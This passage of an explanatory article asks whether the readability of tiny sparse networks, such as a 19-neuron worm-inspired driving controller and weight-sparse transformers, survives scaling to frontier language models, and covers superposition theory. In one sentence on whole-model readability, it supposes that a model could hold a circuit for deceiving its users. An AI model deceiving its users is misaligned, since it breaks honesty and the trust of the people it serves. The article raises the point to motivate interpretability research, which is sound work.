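# Does the interpretability of tiny sparse networks survive scaling to frontier capability?

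## What does it mean to read a neural network, and what changes when it grows?

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many small arithmetic units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another through connections whose strengths are called weights. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than a programmer. The procedure adjusts them little by little until the network's outputs fit a large set of examples, and the result is a long list of numbers with no explanation attached. Reading a network means working out from those numbers how it produces its behaviour, which is what the branch of AI research called mechanistic interpretability aims to do.

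Researchers have come closest to reading networks that are tiny or have very few connections. A well-known one steers a car with 19 control neurons. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants have millions of times as many, and researchers disagree about whether the properties that make a small network readable can survive that much growth.

### A single neuron

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. The neuron's activation is a simple nonlinear function of that sum. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

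A neuron with four inputs might have weights of 2, 0, −1 and 0, and a bias of −0.5. On the inputs 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and −0.7, the sum is 2 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 1.3, so the activation is 1.3. On the inputs 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and −0.7, the sum is −1.2, and ReLU makes it zero. Only the first and third inputs matter, since the other two weights are zero. The neuron is active when the first input is high and the third is low. If the first input stood for "this is a quotation mark" and the third for "this is inside a comment", the neuron would detect quotation marks outside comments.

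Neurons sit in layers, and in a language model the layers share a common workspace. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has its own list of numbers that runs through the whole network, the residual stream. A layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention block, which moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which holds the neurons. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the layer as

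h′ = h + Attn(h), followed by h″ = h′ + MLP(h′), where MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂.

Here h is the stream, σ is the nonlinear function, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each row of the matrix W₁ holds one neuron's input weights, and the matching column of W₂ holds its output weights. If the neuron above has output weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1.5, its activation of 1.3 adds 1.95 to the fourth number in the stream, raising it from −0.7 to 1.25, and leaves the other three unchanged. Because every block only adds to the stream, the stream at any layer is the sum of its starting values and the earlier blocks' contributions. A researcher can examine these contributions one at a time.

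### What "sparse" refers to

The toy neuron is easy to read because most of its weights are zero. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights in the whole model are zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of this kind for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

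An activation-sparse model can have ordinary dense weights, but only a few of its neurons are active on any one input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small one with five layers of 8,192 neurons each. For every token, a rule called TopK keeps the eight largest activations in a layer and zeroes the others. Tracing a prediction through that network therefore involves few neurons, though each still has 512 weights. The weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained also have a mild activation limit of one in four, so their results do not isolate weight sparsity perfectly.

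Companies also call a mixture of experts sparse, but in a different sense. This design splits a layer's neurons into blocks, called experts, and a routing component picks a few to run for each token, which saves computation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) uses the word this way in announcing a very large Chinese language model that runs 16 of its 896 experts at a time. Nearly all the weights inside an expert are nonzero, so Gao and colleagues class mixtures of experts as weight-dense. We therefore can't infer whether a model is readable from a developer's claim that it is sparser.

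### Units, circuits and whole models

Readability comes at several levels, and much confusion in the debate comes from sliding between them.

Unit-level readability means being able to say what one neuron or weight does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) gives a good example, a neuron in a weight-sparse model tested on simple stories. The neuron's sum before the nonlinear function averages −2.0, but it rises as high as 3.9 on verbs of speech such as "announced" and "whispered" and falls to around −7 on "is" and "are".

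A neuron that responds to one such feature of the text is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Neurons in ordinary dense models are mostly polysemantic, perhaps because of superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers therefore also look for features spread across many neurons, mainly with two tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. A transcoder learns to reproduce the output of a block such as the MLP from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Both tools involve a choice that reading neurons does not, because neurons are part of the architecture, whereas features are, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "hypotheses about variables used by the model".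 *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the same activity can be decomposed into features in more than one way.

Circuit-level readability means being able to explain how the network produces a particular behaviour. Knowing that a neuron detects speech verbs is not enough to know what later layers do with that information, if anything. For example, one of the OpenAI models has a neuron that is active on both single and double opening quotation marks. Explaining how the model closes a string with the right mark also requires a second neuron, which distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head that carries that information to the end of the string. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states more generally that neurons show which concepts a model captures but cannot directly explain its predictions.

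Whole-model readability means being able to say what the entire network computes, including behaviour that nobody thought to look for. A collection of circuits falls well short of this, because researchers have to choose a behaviour before searching for its circuit. Gao and colleagues, for example, wrote 20 small programming tasks by hand, each a choice between two continuations. Barez and colleagues add that most circuit-finding methods account for a single token of output, while the behaviour people worry about may unfold over thousands. They also say that an analysis can find one real pathway and miss others doing the same job. These limits matter most when trying to show that a behaviour is absent, because reading a hundred circuits for other behaviours doesn't establish that a model has no circuit for deceiving its users.

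### How researchers measure readability

The usual test of a single neuron is whether a plain-English description of it predicts its activity on text not used to write the description. OpenAI researchers introduced the procedure in 2023, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it. GPT-4 receives five 64-token excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with the activations rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and writes a description. It then uses only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of new text. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values, so 1 is a perfect prediction.

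Guessing a neuron's activation on every token takes a lot of compute, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two variants that take less. In detection, the scoring model identifies which passages activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it identifies which tokens within a passage do so. Both scores run from 0 to 1, with chance at 0.5. The two methods catch different faults. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a description that names the right tokens but ignores their context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Korznikov and colleagues used a simple form of detection. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, a model wrote a description and then sorted 20 held-out examples, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score was the share it sorted correctly.

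A description can score highly and still miss much of what activates a neuron. A neuron might be very active on Canadian cities and somewhat less active on recipes. If the excerpts with the strongest activations are all about cities, the description will say "Canadian cities". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed a stricter test and applied it to 300 neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, whose descriptions had all scored at least 0.8. The test measures precision (the share of sentences fitting the description that activate the neuron) and recall (the share of sentences activating the neuron that fit the description). "Canadian cities" would have excellent precision but poor recall, because it leaves out recipes. Scores are also hard to compare between studies, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* attributes most of their variance to choices in the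 scoring pipeline. A gap between two models scored by the same pipeline is much better evidence than either score alone.

Description scores concern what a neuron responds to, while ablation tests whether it has any effect. A researcher overwrites the neuron's activation, runs the network again and sees how the output changes. The replacement can be zero, as in the work of Korznikov and colleagues, or the neuron's average over the training text, as in that of Gao and colleagues, and the choice affects the result. Suppose a neuron sits at 3.0 on nearly all text and rises to 3.2 on quotation marks. Zeroing it removes a constant that later layers may depend on for other purposes, so the damage overstates the neuron's role in handling quotations. Substituting the average removes little besides the response to quotation marks.

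The same operation, zeroing neurons, can test whether a circuit is sufficient and whether it is necessary. Given a story that begins "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network of Korznikov and colleagues assigns the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. When every neuron outside a circuit of 11 is zeroed, the probability is still about 0.93, or 95 per cent of the original, so the circuit is nearly sufficient. When only those 11 are zeroed, the probability drops to about a fifth of the original, so they are largely necessary, though other parts of the network account for the remaining fifth. Circuits are normally incomplete. According to Barez and colleagues, a typical circuit accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

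A circuit that included the whole network would pass both tests but explain nothing, so Gao and colleagues search for the smallest circuit that still does a task to a fixed standard. The standard is an average loss of 0.15, or roughly a probability of 0.86 on the right answer. They measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that join one part to another. A neuron with a single input and a single output has two edges. The count is objective and easy to compare between models, but they call it "only a proxy for interpretability". To check that the circuits made sense, they also worked through three of them by hand, which took a researcher about a day each.

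### Wider, deeper, broader

The largest American developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so Kimi K3, whose weights are public, is a useful guide to the scale of frontier models. Its developer, Moonshot AI, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights, of which 104 billion are used to process each token. Kimi K3 correctly answers 93.5 per cent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond and can work through long programming jobs with little supervision. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that when Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored higher on AA-Briefcase, a test of professional knowledge work.

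According to its published dimensions, each of 92 layers has 896 selectable experts plus two that run for every token, and each expert has 3,072 neurons. That comes to about 254 million neurons, of which about 5 million are used per token. (The remaining layer is an ordinary dense one.) At a minute per neuron, one person would need nearly five centuries to look at them all. The individual neurons are also more complicated. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes experts in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of 3,584 inputs, passes each through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. Including its output weights, such a neuron has 10,752 weights, compared with the three that mattered in the toy neuron.

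Any test of whether networks stay readable as they grow to frontier scale must also measure capability, because a network can stay readable simply by staying weak. The usual measure is pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token, and the fair comparison is between a readable model and an ordinary one with the same loss. A network can grow in three directions, and staying readable in one does not mean it will stay readable in the others.

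A network grows wider when it gets more neurons per layer and a longer residual stream. The residual stream has 7,168 numbers per token in Kimi K3 and 256 in the model of Korznikov and colleagues. Readability survives widening if the share of neurons with accurate descriptions holds steady and the smallest circuit for a given task doesn't grow. Even a steady share may not be enough, because if 99 per cent of Kimi K3's neurons were readable, 2.5 million would still be unreadable, and a circuit can be as small as the 11 neurons needed for "eat".

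Depth is the number of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block, and a signal can pass through or go around each one, so five layers offer 2¹⁰ routes, or 1,024, and 93 layers offer 2¹⁸⁶, about 10⁵⁶. Kimi K3 is more complicated still, because its layers do not simply add to one running sum. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that each layer can draw selectively on earlier layers. For a network to stay readable as it gets deeper, the length of a circuit would have to depend on the difficulty of the task rather than the number of layers available, and small errors in describing each step would have to stay small over dozens of steps. Depth gets less attention than width. When Gao and colleagues tested how their method scales, they widened their models and kept the number of layers constant.

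The third direction is breadth, the range of things a network can do. Korznikov and colleagues trained on short children's stories, and Gao and colleagues trained on Python code. Kimi K3 handles prose, code, images and video. One neuron in the story model is active on loud noises, and children's stories may contain little else for it to respond to. If the training text also included chemistry papers and court judgments, the same neuron might take on a second meaning. So a description would have to hold across everything the model processes, and the circuit for one task would have to stay distinct from those for thousands of others. Even within Python, when Gao and colleagues took parts of their circuits that had a clear meaning on the task and checked them against all the training data, only some kept a single meaning.

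## What could be read in the 19-neuron driving network?

The steering network has 19 control neurons, few enough for a researcher to examine each one. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues trained it to keep a car in its lane. They call the design a neural circuit policy. In robotics, a policy is a rule that turns observations into actions. The article draws on Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which gives the wiring rules, the parameter counts and the analysis of individual neurons in more detail.

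### From camera image to steering command

A forward-facing camera supplies 30 frames a second, each scaled to 200 by 78 pixels. Each frame first passes through a convolutional network, in which small filters slide across the image and respond to local patterns such as edges. Five convolutional layers reduce the frame to eight small maps, and another step condenses each map into four numbers. The control network receives only these 32 numbers. Lechner and Hasani's team call the numbers features, but Hasani does not identify what property of the road any of them represents.

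The control network turns the 32 numbers into one, the curvature of the path the car should follow. A fixed formula converts the curvature into a steering-wheel angle. During the road tests, the car travelled at a constant 4.47 metres per second, about 16 kilometres an hour, and the network controlled only the steering. The team trained the convolutional and control networks together on recordings of human driving to reduce the squared difference between the predicted curvature and the curvature the human drove.

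### Wiring modelled on a worm

The driving network's layout comes from *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons and about 8,000 synapses (connections between neurons). In the worm's movement circuits, sensory neurons pass signals to interneurons, interneurons to command neurons, and command neurons to the motor neurons that control the muscles. The driving network has the same four layers. The 32 features serve as the sensory neurons, and the 19 neurons are 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron.

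A program draws the individual connections at random, following a few rules, rather than copying them from the worm. It links each sensory neuron to a fixed number of randomly chosen interneurons, and gives each link an even chance of being excitatory (raising the receiving neuron's activity) or inhibitory (lowering it). If an interneuron ends up with no inputs, the program gives it the average number of inputs. The same procedure links interneurons to command neurons. Command neurons also connect to one another, and these loops let the network carry information from one frame to the next. Training then sets the strength of each connection without changing the layout.

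The driving network is only moderately sparse. It has 253 connections, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every input and every control neuron were connected to every control neuron. That share is far larger than in the sparsest language models of Gao and colleagues. The driving network is probably easy to inspect more because it is small than because it is sparse, since Hasani could plot the activity of all its control neurons on half a page.

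Earlier controllers from the same group were modeled more closely on the worm. *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) kept the actual wiring of the tap-withdrawal circuit, which makes the worm back away when something taps its dish, and retrained its parameters to control robots. Hasani compared this 28-synapse circuit with randomly wired circuits that had the same number of neurons and synapses. On a pole-balancing task, it averaged 866 points and the random circuits averaged 138, though results varied a lot between runs. The thesis also describes a 39-neuron parking controller that the group wired by hand from small building blocks, so they knew every neuron's function before training started. The driving network is harder to interpret because its neurons learn their functions during training, and researchers have to work out afterwards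 what those functions are.

Even in the worm, a complete wiring diagram only partly predicts how signals travel between neurons. Randi and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by using light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others, which let them measure signals between more than 23,000 pairs. The predictions fall short partly because worm neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with, and the diagram doesn't include those routes. In an artificial network, every influence passes through a weight that researchers can look up, but they still have to run the network and measure its activity to learn what its connections do.

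### The equation for one neuron

The toy neuron described earlier computes its activation afresh from each input. The neurons in the driving network have a state that changes continuously, according to a differential equation borrowed from models of nerve cells:

C dx/dt = g (x_leak − x) + Σⱼ wⱼ σⱼ (Eⱼ − x), where σⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−γⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ))).

Here x is the neuron's state and dx/dt is its rate of change. C is the capacitance, and a larger C makes the neuron change more slowly. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls x back towards a resting value, x_leak, with strength g. The sum covers every neuron j that connects to this one. Each connection has a maximum strength wⱼ and a gate σⱼ, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open) depending on the sending neuron's state, xⱼ. The gate is half open when xⱼ equals μⱼ, and γⱼ sets how abruptly it opens. The connection pulls x towards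 Eⱼ, and the pull weakens as x gets close to that value. A high Eⱼ makes the connection excitatory and a low one makes it inhibitory.

Suppose a neuron has C = 1, g = 1 and a resting value of 0, with one incoming connection of strength 4 and E = 1. While the gate is closed, only the leak acts, and the state drifts towards 0 with a time constant of 1 (the time it takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance). When the gate opens fully, the equation becomes dx/dt = −x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 5x. The state now moves towards 0.8, and its time constant drops to 1/5. The input therefore changes both the value the state approaches and how fast it approaches it. In general the time constant is 1 / (g/C + Σⱼ wⱼσⱼ/C), and because it varies with the input, Hasani calls these neurons liquid time-constant (LTC) neurons.

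LTC neurons can do more than ordinary ones, so a count of 19 somewhat understates the network's complexity. Hasani fed a cosine wave to a single LTC neuron and then trained networks with fixed time constants to reproduce its output, which took at least ten neurons. Each LTC connection also has four parameters (w, γ, μ and E), where an ordinary connection has one weight. The control network's 253 connections therefore account for 1,012 of its 1,065 trainable parameters.

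### What the cells did on the road

The group compared their network with three others. Two had 64 recurrent neurons behind a convolutional front end of the same design. One was an LSTM, a widely used type of network with built-in memory, and the other was a CT-RNN, a continuous-time network with fixed time constants. The third was a purely convolutional network with about five million parameters and no memory of earlier frames.

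On recorded driving, the 19-neuron network did about as well as the best alternative. Hasani reports an average squared error of 3.22, against 3.17 for the LSTM network and 4.28 for the convolutional one. Replacing the worm-like layout with random or full wiring raised the error to about 5.2. These gaps are only suggestive, because the errors varied by about 4 or 5 between test splits. The advantage was clearer on a private road, where the 19-neuron network left the road less often than the others when the researchers added random noise to the camera images.

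To find out what individual neurons did, Hasani mapped each neuron's activity along a lap of the test track. The thesis includes maps for all the neurons but describes only five in writing. One interneuron becomes active in left turns, and another in right turns. One command neuron is active on straight stretches and switches off in left turns. A second command neuron's activity stays low, and Hasani interprets it as handling small corrections on the straights. The fifth is the motor neuron, whose activity follows the steering. According to separate maps of each neuron's time constant, the left-turn interneuron reacts faster during left turns, while the motor neuron changes more smoothly in turns than on straights.

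Hasani goes further in IST Austria's press release *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), saying that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". The maps don't establish that, because they show only that a neuron's activity correlates with a type of road. Nobody tested whether a written description of a neuron predicted its activity on a different road, or silenced the left-turn interneuron to see whether the car then failed to turn left. Hasani did use ablation elsewhere in the thesis, on LSTM cells trained for other tasks. The choice of route is also a problem, because on repeated laps of one track a given bend always comes with the same trees and shadows, so a neuron that responded to the scenery could seem to respond to the turn.

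The group presents another result as a strength, but it also makes the neurons' individual roles look less distinct. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of neurons that captures the most variation in their activity. In the 19-neuron network, this combination captured 92 per cent of the variation, and its value differed between bends and straights. The equivalent figures were 83 per cent for the convolutional network, 60 per cent for the CT-RNN and 51 per cent for the LSTM network. This suggests that most of the 19 neurons rise and fall together, or in opposition, as the road bends. The left-turn and right-turn interneurons may carry much the same signal with opposite signs. If so, the network is easy to summarise largely because its neurons have few situations to distinguish.

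### Where the network looks

The claim about attention is based on a different method, VisualBackProp, which produces a heat map of the parts of an image that a convolutional network responds to. It averages the last layer's feature maps into one image, enlarges it, multiplies it by the average feature map of the layer before, and repeats this back to the first layer. Areas that are active at every layer appear bright in the heat map.

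In these heat maps, the front end trained with the 19-neuron controller focused on the road's horizon, which Hasani regards as the right place to look when steering. The LSTM network's front end focused mostly on the roadsides, and changes in light affected it strongly. The CT-RNN front end's focus was inconsistent, and the purely convolutional network focused on the roadsides, not the road. Adding noise to the images changed the 19-neuron network's heat maps the least.

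This calculation does not include any of the 19 neurons. It starts at the last convolutional layer and weights all of that layer's maps equally, so a map that the controller doesn't use counts as much as one it depends on. Three of the front ends began with the same design and differed after training with different controllers, so comparing them gives evidence of how the controller affects what the front end learns, but does not show how the controller uses it.

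### The part nobody read

The convolutional front end has 79,420 parameters, almost 99 per cent of the total, and nobody has read it neuron by neuron. Co-author Alexander Amini says in MIT CSAIL's press release, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, that it "has nothing to do with the actual steering of the vehicle". This is hard to accept, because according to the same press release the front end determines which parts of the image matter, and the group trained it to reduce steering errors. One of its 32 features might already track how sharply the road bends to the left. If so, the left-turn interneuron could be doing little more than passing that feature along, and most of the interesting computation would happen in the front end. Until someone reads the features, we can't tell how much the 19 neurons contribute to the driving.

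Hasani also interprets the 19 neurons only individually and doesn't attempt a circuit-level account. Such an account would trace the left-turn signal from particular features through particular connections to the motor neuron, then test that path by cutting it. This looks feasible with 253 connections.

The driving task is also very narrow. The network has one output, and Lechner and colleagues removed lane changes, crossings and congested traffic from the recordings used for the offline comparison. Almost everything the controller needs to represent therefore relates to the curvature of the road, which helps explain why its neurons are easy to label. They propose such networks for "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system", not as a replacement for large general-purpose ones.

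### Testing where the readability comes from

The original experiments changed the type of neuron, the wiring and the number of neurons at once, so they can't show which of these made the network readable. A team including four of the original authors later separated these factors in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* (Farsang, Lechner and colleagues, 2024). They compared LTC neurons, whose connections imitate chemical synapses, with CT-RNN neurons, whose connections imitate electrical ones. An electrical synapse lets current flow directly between two cells, with no gate and no level E of its own, so the receiving neuron follows the sending one. The team tested each neuron type with both worm-like and full wiring, having the networks drive through summer and winter scenes in a realistic simulator.

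They also replaced inspecting maps with a numerical score. For each neuron, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the road's curvature, ignored the sign, and averaged the results across the network. A score of 1 would mean every neuron tracks the curvature perfectly.

| Synapses and wiring | Neurons | Connections | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter | Crash rate, summer, heavy noise |
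|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, worm-like | 19 | 444 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Chemical, full | 19 | 1,577 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Electrical, worm-like | 19 | 444 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Electrical, worm-like | 64 | 1,700 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Electrical, full | 64 | 8,192 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Among networks with chemical synapses, fully wired ones were at least as readable on this measure as sparse ones, despite having more than three times as many connections. Sparsity seemed to matter for the electrical networks, since the 64-neuron version scored much higher with worm-like wiring than with full wiring. So either the more elaborate neuron or the sparser wiring was enough to keep most neurons tracking the road.

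The two electrical networks with worm-like wiring are the closest this line of work comes to a test of scaling. Going from 19 to 64 neurons lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.57 in summer and from 0.63 to 0.52 in winter. The larger network was slightly more accurate on held-out recordings and crashed less in heavy noise, but its neurons were harder to label. The drop in correlation is small compared with the differences between neurons, which had a standard deviation of about 0.3. It is also ambiguous, because the extra neurons may have become less readable or may have started to represent something other than curvature. For example, a neuron that reliably detected the edge of the road would be readable, but it would score badly here if its activity didn't follow the curvature.

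In Farsang and colleagues' heat maps, the front ends focused on the road itself in summer and on its edges in winter. The focus on the horizon found earlier may therefore have depended on the original track and training data as well as on the controller.

In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) measure interpretability in a way that could deal with the ambiguity in the correlation scores. They treat a small controller as interpretable to the extent that it is disentangled, meaning that different neurons handle different factors of the task, such as separate skills or strategies. They find these factors with decision trees, which sort situations by a series of yes-or-no questions. A neuron can therefore score well by consistently tracking one factor, even if that factor isn't curvature. The method depends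 on the trees finding the right factors, which is easier for a robot with a handful of behaviours than for a model that writes essays and code. Like Farsang and colleagues, they studied only compact controllers.

### From liquid networks to language models

Growing these networks required a faster way to run them. An LTC network has no simple formula for its next state, so a program called a solver has to advance the equation in small steps, six for every camera frame in the driving network. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks*, identify these solvers as the main obstacle to scaling and replace them with an approximate formula:

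x(t) = σ(−f t) g + (1 − σ(−f t)) h.

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as before, t is time, and f, g and h are the outputs of small neural networks that take in the current state and input. The state is a blend of g and h, and f controls how quickly the blend shifts from one to the other, much as the time constant did in the original equation. A single evaluation gives the state at any time, which makes the network much faster to train and run. Its individual connections are harder to interpret, though, because the original equation gave each one its own strength, threshold and target level, while f, g and h are learned functions that someone would also have to interpret.

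In 2023 Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Daniela Rus, who also co-wrote the driving article, founded Liquid AI, which develops language models. Its LFM2 models, introduced in July 2025, have little in common with the driving network beyond the name "liquid". The version with 1.2 billion parameters has 16 blocks. Six use attention, as in an ordinary transformer, and the other ten use short convolutions that combine each token with the few before it. Each convolution block also calculates two sets of gates from its input and multiplies the signal by one set before the convolution and the other after. These gates are distantly related to the input-dependent time constant. LFM2 has no worm-like layers, sparse random wiring or differential equation, and its weights are dense.

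No one, including Liquid AI, appears to have published a neuron-by-neuron reading of these models. The designers also dropped the original wiring and neuron equation as liquid networks grew from about a thousand control parameters to more than a billion. That growth therefore does not show whether readability survives scaling.

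## Why do neurons take on several meanings as a network learns more?

Researchers found polysemantic neurons in image classifiers well before today's chatbots existed. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes a well-known neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. The usual explanation is superposition, though Barez and colleagues still call it a hypothesis. If it is right, a network that learns more has more to fit into its neurons, and making the network larger will not automatically make them easier to interpret.

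### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which superposition happens in plain view. It takes a list of n numbers, x, each giving the strength of one feature. It compresses them into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild the original list:

h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

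Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features back out, and b is a list of biases. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on important features cost more. Because the researchers generated the features themselves, they knew exactly what the network had to store, which nobody knows for a real language model.

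Without the ReLU, the network does best by giving each of the m most important features its own dimension and ignoring the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on how rare the features are. With five features and two dimensions, the network still stores only two features if all five are always present. If each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stores all five, in directions that form a regular pentagon.

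Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so they overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart and overlap by −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, and the biases are zero, the five outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the two negative values, and a negative bias can remove the two false readings of 0.31. If the squared length of each direction is 1.45 and each bias is −0.45, the outputs become 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0. But weak signals then come out too low, so a feature at strength 0.5 produces a reading of only 0.28.

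The arrangement fails badly when certain pairs of features occur together. If features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, their contributions largely cancel, and the network outputs zero for both. It also outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which lies between them but is absent from the input. Superposition therefore helps only when such pairs rarely occur together. If each of the five features is present 10 per cent of the time, a fifth of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, that share drops to 2 per cent.

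The m compressed numbers in this network aren't strictly neurons, because no nonlinear function acts on them individually. So Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, every neuron served a single feature. When each feature was present 3 per cent of the time, a few highly polysemantic neurons handled the less important features, and at 0.1 per cent every neuron was highly polysemantic. Many of the mixed neurons had one large weight for a main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic if you examine only its strongest activations, which may be why descriptions based on those activations miss so much.

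Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". On that view, a dense model simulates a readable network that has many more neurons than the model does.

### Dividing up a limited capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, work out which features end up sharing. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

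Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)².

A feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1, and each feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. The loss is lowest when a little more capacity would reduce it at the same rate, λ, for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if its rate is above λ even at full capacity, and it gets nothing if its rate is below λ even at zero capacity.

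"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" solves exactly for when features share dimensions in a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, where feature i has importance vᵢ. Sharing depends on the features' kurtosis, k, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. For a feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength, positive or negative, k is one divided by its frequency. When k is 3 or less, no features share a dimension. When k is higher, a feature gets its own dimension if vᵢ is above a threshold λ, gets none if vᵢ is below 2λ/(k − 1), and shares dimensions with other features if vᵢ is in between.

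When k = 21 and λ = 1, features with an importance above 1 each get a full dimension, those below 0.1 get none, and a feature at 0.55 gets half of one. Widening the layer adds capacity, which lowers λ. At λ = 0.5, the feature at 0.55 gets a full dimension, but features between 0.05 and 0.1, which the smaller network did not represent, now share dimensions. Widening therefore separates the important features and adds minor ones that overlap. How polysemantic the wider network is depends largely on how many of these minor features there are. Rarity also matters, because raising k to 201 lets features with an importance as low as a hundredth of λ share dimensions.

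### Computing with overlapping features

A network also has to compute with the features it stores. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that receives yes-or-no features, only a few of them true at once, and computes the logical AND of every pair. The obvious design gives each pair of features, x₁ and x₂, its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, that takes 499,500 neurons.

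This design needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it is active whenever at least two features in its subset are true. You can't tell from one active neuron which features those are, so later layers check whether A and B are both true by averaging all the neurons that connect to both. If both are true, the average is about 1. If A and another feature C are true but B is not, only the few of these neurons that also connect to C are active, and the average is close to 0. For m features, the number of neurons grows roughly as m^(2/3), even when the inputs themselves overlap, while the number of pairs grows as m².

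A neuron in such a layer has no meaning of its own, since it takes part in many ANDs and each AND depends on an average over many neurons. Training may not need to produce this arrangement, because Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already represents all the pairs in a form that later layers can read.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a limit on how many features a layer can compute this way. The weights have to specify which set of ANDs the network computes, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits for m′ output features. Because n neurons have about n² weights between them, they can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Merely storing features is much easier, and the number that n neurons can store may grow exponentially with n. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on computation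 is around a hundred features per neuron in a layer of 1,000 neurons and around a thousand in a layer of 10,000, so more features can share each neuron in a wider layer. The same result limits how many weights can be zero before a network computes fewer features.

These proofs concern what networks can do, and it is less clear what trained networks do. Adler and Shavit cite later work that found one of their techniques in small networks after ordinary training. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports dense circuits in a toy version of the pairwise task, unlike the sparse ones the theorists designed. Bhagat and colleagues argued in 2025 that such compressed computation is probably not computation in superposition, but *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion for training that minimises the fourth power of the errors.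 Weights may overlap as well as features, a complication that Olah, Turner and Conerly examine in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025).

### A link with scaling laws

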